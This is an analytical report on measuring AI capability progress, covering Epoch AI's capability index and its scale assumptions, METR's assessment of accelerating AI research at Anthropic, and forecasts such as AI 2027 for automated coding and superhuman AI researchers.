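Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a new benchmark can change the score of an old model. In the December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, with 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. The revisions are usually small compared with several years of progress, but they can change which model held a record.

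The scale's fixed points may also move. A reply in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gave 150 as the score of GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but by December 2025 that score was assigned to GPT-5 at its high setting. If the high setting is more capable, each ECI point now stands for slightly more than it did at launch. Epoch AI says it may revisit these reference scores again.

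Other researchers already use the ECI to measure capability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. The median paper tested models 10.45 ECI points behind the best model available at the time, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year. This gap was growing by about 4 points a year. However, most papers don't say when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. Among 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

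The gap could have grown because the frontier sped up, even if academics are no slower than before. A constant delay of nine months would leave a researcher 4.5 points behind a frontier that advances by 6 points a year, and 10.5 points behind one that advances by 14.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Gringras and Salahshoor checked some of their results against the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This index is simpler than the ECI because it averages a model's scores on a chosen set of current benchmarks. Readers can see where a score came from, and the method requires no theory about capability or difficulty.

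The drawback appears when the company changes the set of benchmarks, as it must when they saturate. Artificial Analysis then releases a new version of the index, most recently version 4.3 in September 2026. Suppose a model averages 80% by scoring 90% on one test and 70% on another. If a harder test on which it scores 20% replaces the first one, its average drops to 45%, although the model is the same. A better model that scores 40% on the new test and 80% on the remaining one averages 60%, which is still below the first model's original 80%. A chart that joins scores from different versions therefore doesn't measure progress. To continue the series, the company would have to run the older models on the new tests, and developers may have withdrawn some of those models by then.

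Even within one version, the average tends to flatten as its benchmarks saturate, just as a single benchmark score does. The ECI avoids the break between versions by linking old and new tests through models tested on both, but it relies on the assumption that benchmark scores follow an S-curve as capability rises.

### Does capability have a unit?

That S-curve is the basis of the most far-reaching objection to the index. A claim that progress has sped up requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements. The Celsius scale has this property, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. Epoch AI says the ECI works similarly in theory, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope means faster progress.

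The objection is that the benchmark scores don't establish this. The scores show which models do better, but the distances between models also depend on the S-curve used to convert the scores. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and place the same models at different distances. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, the data would fix only the order of the models, and anyone could stretch or squeeze parts of the scale without worsening the fit.

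Stretching changes the measured speed. Replace capability C with a new measure f(C), where f is any function that always rises. The speed on the new scale is

df/dt = f′(C) × dC/dt

where f′(C) is how much the scale stretches at that level. Epoch AI's bent line rises by 8.3 points a year up to a level of roughly 127, and by 15.5 afterwards. Let each point above 127 count as only 0.54 of a new point. The later speed becomes 15.5 × 0.54, or 8.4 new points a year, and the acceleration disappears, even though every model keeps its rank.

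METR's time horizon shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Measured in hours, the step between these two models was larger than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI it was 5 points, about four months of progress at the usual rate. Neither scale is inherently the true scale of capability. Both fit the same test results, because the horizon grows roughly exponentially as the ECI rises linearly.

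One could define capability as success on benchmark questions. If all tests shared the same slope, each unit would have a clear meaning because it would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test. The ECI lets slopes vary, so the same gain multiplies the odds by different factors on different tests. Even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions would not measure mathematical ability in general, let alone usefulness at work.

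Some ways of stretching the scale are more plausible than others. The one that removes the 2024 acceleration has to change abruptly at about 127 points. A smooth adjustment that removed it would usually also bend the nearly straight line since September 2024, making progress now appear to be slowing. Anyone who thinks the acceleration is an illusion needs to explain why the scale should change at that level.

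Around 2024, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, all areas where reasoning models do well. The lower part of the ECI scale depends more on older tests of common sense and general knowledge, so a rise from 110 to 120 may reflect a different mix of abilities from a rise from 140 to 150. The newer tests also have steeper slopes, by one estimate about 1.5 times as steep on average as those from before 2024. The ECI corrects for differences in slope, but the correction is reliable only if the S-curve has the right shape for every test.

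METR's results may contain a similar change. The shortest tasks in its original suite are single steps, while most of the longer ones require many steps in a row. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 98%, its success rate rises by only 3 points on single-step tasks, but from 36% to 67% on 20-step tasks. Progress could therefore appear to speed up as models moved from single-step to multi-step tasks. The ECI and METR's horizon would then agree about 2024 partly because both had begun to test multi-step reasoning, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. That fits this explanation, but WeirdML is a single benchmark and may have missed a real change.

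Some of the evidence for a change in 2024 doesn't depend on the choice of scale. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning training, came out ten weeks later and scored 137.6. Stretching the scale could change the size of the jump that came with reasoning models, but o1 would still rank higher. The result does depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes.

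The claim that progress has been more than twice as fast since then is less secure. The rate of 6 points a year comes from models between 126 and 138 points, and the rate of 14 from models between 137 and 162. The two ranges barely overlap, so the rates are comparable only if a point means the same near the bottom of the scale as near the top. Researchers could test this by refitting the index with differently shaped curves, or with only the benchmarks that distinguish among the older models and also among the newer ones. If the later rate stayed about twice the earlier one in every version, a real acceleration would be a better explanation than an uneven scale.

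## Did progress speed up in 2026?

The 2024 acceleration is visible in public data, but whether progress sped up again in 2026 depends on whose data you use. The best scores on the public ECI stayed close to their linear trend of 14 points a year, rising from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over the same months, the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, began to rise faster. In November, METR used the AECI to estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

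Even if progress sped up, AI may not have been the cause. A company can speed up by hiring more people or having several good ideas in a row, and the effect may fade. If the company's own models are doing more of the research, each improvement could help produce the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason they look closely for an acceleration.

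### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of break date

Anthropic calculates the AECI from both public benchmarks and its own internal ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the commentator Todd guessed that the AECI contains more programming and other agentic tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of the public index. He had also heard that Anthropic anchored the AECI scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its numbers too high. That error wouldn't affect a ratio of slopes, because stretching the whole scale evenly multiplies the earlier and later slopes by the same factor.

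The AECI first departed from its trend with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic compared the slope before and after several possible break dates. Two of them gave very different results:

| Break date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
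| Release of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by less than three months more than doubled the ratio. The arithmetic is simple if the two lines meet at the break and only one model comes after it. Let s be the old slope, t the time in years from the break to the new model, and d the number of points by which the model lands above the old line. Then

slope ratio = 1 + d / (s × t)

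A small t makes the ratio large, even if d is modest. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and published a new fit, in which Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year. With those figures, the ratio is 3.6 if the break came two months before the announcement, 2.1 if it came four and a half months before, and 1.4 if it came a full year before. The ratio also depends on when the company announces the model. If Anthropic had waited another month, the old line would have risen by about 1.1 points, and the ratio of 3.6 would have been 2.4 for the same model.

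The distance above the line is easier to interpret. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old line, so at the old rate it arrived about five months early. That is a large jump, but we can't tell from one early model whether later ones will also be early. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the line. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and didn't affect the slope ratio.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump. First, it could have been a fluke, or Anthropic catching up on an index where it had lagged. Second, Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and may have been about five times the size. Third, models could have started to learn general skills that help with all long tasks. Fourth, AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought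 the first two most plausible. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic wrote that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, but that it couldn't publish the details. It did not know whether the steeper slope would last.

Some commentators were reassured by an estimate that put Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI, with a score of about 161. The estimate was not an independent check, because Ramez Naam had produced it by converting Anthropic's own AECI scores to the public scale, as a reader of Todd's essay pointed out.

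### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff used Anthropic's internal data to study whether progress there had sped up and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR accepted free use of the company's models but no money.

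The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see. It included:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- training compute, staff numbers and records of which people had contributed to which advances
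- surveys of how much AI helped each team, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff

The unreleased models matter most for the measurement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three recent ones, listed as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a slope ratio of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it added data from new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Thezvi argues that the internal models rule out describing 2026 as a single step up at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate, a description that the public models alone would still allow.

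| What METR estimated | Rate relative to the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI growth of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9× | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI growth with all developers' models included | 1.4× | |
| Overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks | about 2× | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |

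The 95% interval excludes steady progress, but the range in the second row nearly includes it, since an estimate of 1.1 is barely an acceleration. The interval is narrower because it takes the method of analysis as given.

The overall judgement in the last row compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project reached this judgement after seeing evidence beyond the AECI, though they disagreed among themselves and remained very uncertain. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

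METR said its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AECI consists of tasks whose answers software or a language model can check, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Progress at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and because the AECI had at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less certain.

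A baseline that is too slow would make the acceleration look much larger. For example, if the AECI rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 after, the ratio would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13 points, because the first models scored too low or the period included a lull, the ratio would be about 1.5 with the same recent data.

### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and list the kinds of evidence affected, which included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should for a question this important.

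Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own speed in the coming weeks.

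What METR learned about an earlier Anthropic document is evidence against the suspicion that the company exaggerated the speed of its progress to please investors before selling shares to the public. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

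METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold, so the company had a reason to describe 1.97 as less than 2.

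METR acknowledged that it was not fully independent. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. None of this suggests that the 2× estimate is wrong, but nobody outside the two organisations can reproduce it.

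### Why the public index shows less

The public ECI and METR's assessment differ in which models, companies and tests they cover, so they can both be right.

Public data lag behind internal data. If Anthropic finishes training a model in September and releases it in January, an acceleration that appears in its internal scores this autumn reaches the public index only next year. If the delay were the same for every model, the public trend would eventually show the same slope as the internal one. But if companies start holding back their strongest models for longer, as they might when those models are dangerous, public progress would look slower than internal progress while the delays kept growing.

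The public frontier also includes every developer, and a company that starts behind and catches up improves faster than the frontier does. Catching up could explain why METR's estimate for Anthropic alone, 1.9×, is well above its 1.4× for all developers combined. METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of its measured acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores may be less reliable than Anthropic's.

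The combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even if no company's own growth speeds up. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If Anthropic started with 10% of the total and the two companies grew at constant rates of 10× and 3.5× a year, the total would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because Anthropic would make up more of it each year. Anthropic's own growth also rose far above its usual rate in the first quarter of 2026, but Todd doubted that this could last, since there wasn't enough computing power for sale.

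Finally, the public index may not yet be precise enough to show a moderate acceleration. If the frontier had begun to rise 1.4 times as fast in October 2025, it would have been about 3.7 points above the old trend line by June 2026. Epoch AI's band for the next record then extended roughly 4 points on either side of that line, so a typical record would still have fallen inside it. A 1.9-fold rate would have put the frontier 8.4 points above the line, well outside the band.

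The measured rate also depends on the start date. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose at 15 points a year, compared with the usual 14. Starting from GPT-5 Pro, which beat the record by only 0.3 points in October, gives 18 points a year, or 1.3 times the usual rate. The public data to June 2026 are therefore evidence against the best released models having improved twice as fast as usual, but not against an increase of 30% or 40%.

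METR's time horizon would be a natural test of this, as it covers the kind of programming work where Anthropic seems to have sped up most. Todd proposed this test in the spring and calculated that Mythos Preview should have an 80% horizon of about six hours if the AECI was right, which would be six months of progress in two months. But METR's tasks stopped giving reliable values at about that point. Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement in METR's next update, whose title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

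### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and called this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed. But the overall speedup could instead be 1.3 or 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI would be adding between about a quarter of the old rate and 1.6 times the old rate.

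METR was most confident in ruling out growth in training compute as a competing explanation. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but its growth had not accelerated, so it couldn't explain why capability had. Outsiders couldn't have established this as firmly, because developers no longer reveal the training compute of their best models. Better ideas from people, more staff, more compute for experiments or better data could still explain the acceleration. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some algorithms help more in larger training runs, so steady growth in compute could still produce rising gains.

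The case for AI as the main cause comes mostly from inside Anthropic. The company's researchers told METR that AI helped them mainly as an assistant. They said it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life" there. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A similar poll in April about Mythos Preview averaged 4 times.

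METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. The difference between the two can be put into a formula. If productivity rises by a factor u while compute stays the same, a simple assumption is that the speed of progress rises by

u^β

where β, between 0 and 1, says how much progress depends on researchers' work rather than on compute. Todd argued in the spring that a real productivity gain of 1.6×, an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, would speed up progress by about 1.2×. That implies a β of 0.39. Anthropic thought it would take about ten times the 4× gain its staff reported to double the speed of progress, which implies a β of only 0.19.

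| True productivity gain | Progress if β = 0.39 | Progress if β = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 4× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 12× | 2.6× | 1.6× |

A twelvefold gain could thus be more than enough to explain a doubling, or far too little. The table's baseline is also a world without AI, whereas METR compared 2026 with 2024 and 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. And β may fall as productivity rises, because new ideas add little without the compute to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers the extreme form of this limit. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

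### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

There is good evidence that programmers sometimes misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%. The tasks with AI actually took 19% longer. Measured by output per hour, they thought AI had made them 1.25 times as productive, when the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5.

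This result only partly undermines Anthropic's polls, though it is often used to dismiss them. If Anthropic's staff also overestimated by a factor of 1.5, their true gain would still be eightfold. Their error could easily be larger, since it is harder to imagine working without AI after a year of using it for everything. The models have also changed.

In a later trial by METR (2026), some developers expected so much from AI that they avoided the study or held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR considered its estimate of the speedup a likely lower bound. It expected this selection problem to get worse as models improve. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. In its February progress report, METR presented the data as a sign that the newer models do speed developers up.

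Surveys, by contrast, are cheap and include heavy users, but they depend on people's guesses. In its own spring survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced. The distinction matters because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who uses it to make ten extra charts has produced far more work, but may not have brought the next model any closer.

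METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. Anthropic had used a survey to argue that AI was not speeding up its research dangerously. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its low opinion of the autumn polls was consistent with this earlier criticism, even though those polls favoured METR's own conclusion.

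### What data would settle it

Finding out whether the rate rose will take more models and better tests. If models keep appearing at regular intervals, the uncertainty of a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period to the power of 1.5, so doubling the period after the break makes the slope almost three times as precise. Developers would have to score all their models, including unreleased ones, on the same tasks and date each model by the end of its training. Analysts would also have to fix the break date in advance. October 2025 would be a fair choice for judging 2027, since nobody can now move it to suit the result. It is just as important to add harder tasks, without which the AECI will flatten as its benchmarks saturate, and tasks that people have to judge, without which nobody will know how far the acceleration extends beyond work that software can check.

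Even a perfect measurement of speed would not show what caused it. The clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which a company randomly assigned some research teams to use an older model for several months and gave every team the same compute. The difference in what the teams achieved would show how much the newer model contributed. The company would have to assign whole teams, because an individual who writes code faster may just wait longer for experiments to finish. This experiment is unlikely, because a company racing its competitors has little reason to slow some of its teams down.

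An easier method is to record who had the idea for each improvement in a new model, who carried it out and how much compute the tests used. Anthropic's records of who contributed to past advances, which METR has seen, are a start. Comparing companies would also help if some adopted AI for research earlier than others and their progress sped up in the same order.

Self-reported productivity in the polls doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If that gain is real, progress should speed up by another factor of about 1.3 with a β of 0.39, or about 1.1 with a β of 0.19. The models that Anthropic trains with that help should then land above even the steeper line that METR fitted, which outsiders could check. If they land on or below it, either the staff overestimated their gains or something else is slowing Anthropic's progress.

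## Forecasts since 2025 and how they compare with real work

Several recent forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizon or a capability index to predict when AI will be able to do AI research without people. Like the earlier forecasts from training compute, they combine a starting level, a growth rate and a guess about the level at which something important happens. There is now better evidence for checking them, because some AI companies publish data on how often AI completes their own researchers' tasks. So far, these data show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do.

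### From a time horizon to an automated coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading AI company and then, during 2027, reaches superintelligence, an ability far beyond that of the best people. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, which means they put at least half of the probability on years after 2027.

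Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its main programming milestone, the automated coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The simplest way to get from a time horizon to a date for the automated coder is

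wait = T × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

where T is the doubling time. For the current horizon, take four hours at 80% success, the figure that Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours. That is 1,500 times as long, which takes 10.6 doublings. Counting from April 2026, these are the dates for two doubling times and two requirements:

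| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 10.6 | June 2032 | October 2029 |
| One working year | 9.0 | July 2031 | April 2029 |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four brings the date forward by more than two years in either row. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes only 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by 11 months at the slower rate and 6 at the faster one. The larger effect of the doubling time is convenient, because measurements can improve the estimate of it but don't show what horizon an automated coder needs.

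The result changes again if the doublings themselves get quicker. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The three-year horizon then arrives in mid-2028 instead of late 2029. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4 / 0.1 = 40 months in total, so an unlimited horizon would arrive by August 2029. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called this a serious weakness of forecasting from time horizons. People disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and it is unclear whether any finite horizon is long enough for an automated coder.

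The forecast behind *AI 2027* allowed for a four-month doubling time and faster doublings later. Early evidence favoured the shorter doubling time. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors within weeks of its release, noted that OpenAI's newest models were on the faster curve. METR's later estimates of the doubling time since 2024 were shorter still.

The group's dates have nevertheless moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before that point. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had released its enlarged task suite. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI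 Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

### Replacing the time horizon with uplift

In August 2026 the group added two other ways to date the automated coder. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the part above 1:

wait = T × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

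Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, uplift would reach 20 in spring 2028.

For the doubling time, he relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their typical answer rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so the part above 1 rose 12-fold. He reasoned that exaggeration would not affect the growth rate if it stayed constant. He still chose a slower rate than the surveys suggested, in deference to colleagues who thought it was slower.

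The other method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. But the same few people chose the uncertain inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams had chosen them.

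### How the predictions in *AI 2027* have fared

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario for each prediction. A pace of 100% means that progress matched the scenario, and 50% means that it was half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace for the numerical predictions at about 65%, and in July they raised it to about 75%.

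| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The clearest error was in the forecast for the programming benchmark. The score was 72% when the scenario was written, so models made less than a fifth of the expected gain. Other forecasters made similar errors that year. In a survey whose results Epoch AI helped to analyse, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A review of old predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence also found that they were too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

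The grade for time horizons depends on the comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The overall figure similarly depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

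Research uplift also fell behind, mostly because the group later lowered its estimate for early 2025. It had written the scenario before METR published the trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The group's estimate for the end of 2025 came out close to its original estimate for early 2025. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project (2026) argued that the revision may make the grade unfairly harsh, because uplift did grow during 2025.

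In autumn 2025, an outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged the scenario only about a month behind schedule. It looked mostly at whether the described events had happened, an easier test than meeting a numerical target. By August 2026, China had not merged its AI projects, which the scenario had expected by the middle of the year, and the group doubted that American developers had reached the level of security it had described. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

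In August the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. That moved the scenario's takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

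### The update of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts more than anything in the preceding year. Five days after it was published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If AI caused 80% of METR's estimated doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, its effect is 2^0.8, or 1.74. In August, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4% under Kokotajlo's version of the model.

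The update concentrates on a later milestone than the automated coder. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated its date in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending AI's recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
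| Extending staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Running the full model and keeping only runs that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 |

All of the update's contributors now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

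Most of the methods use evidence from the same company, so they are less independent than they look. At 1.3×, the low end of METR's range, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2×, leaving little to explain. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

The February 2027 estimate is also questionable because it comes from the few runs of the model that had predicted the surprise, and in those runs AI researchers also tend to be unusually capable already. Such a large surprise could equally mean that the model is wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2× for May 2026, the dates moved later. They examined several explanations for the model's failure but reached no strong conclusion.

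OpenAI's own figures show a smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. That is 1.17 times Epoch AI's public rate of 14 points a year. If AI has sped up research at OpenAI as much as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, OpenAI's capability scores don't yet show it.

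### Why expert panels give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters. In its June 2026 report on their AI timelines, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. These medians would be later if they allowed for the chance that it doesn't. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

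Participants on Metaculus expect it much sooner. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 about 2,000 of them gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In late July, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for general AI and August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which has a less demanding definition. Among broadly similar forecasters, the choice of definition changed the date by about four years.

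Definitions also explain part of the gap between 2050 and the dates for an automated coder. An automated coder has to replace people in only one occupation, at the companies that know the technology best. The institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of reaching that level in each of 20 occupations by some year. If the chances were independent, the probability of reaching it in all 20 would be only 36%. The chances are in fact linked, so the effect is smaller.

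The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if developers go as fast as technically possible, while the panel's forecasts include the chance that governments or companies slow development.

A disagreement remains after these adjustments. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their definition is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet their date is more than 20 years earlier. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, but Lifland's earlier forecasts were already for dates long before 2050.

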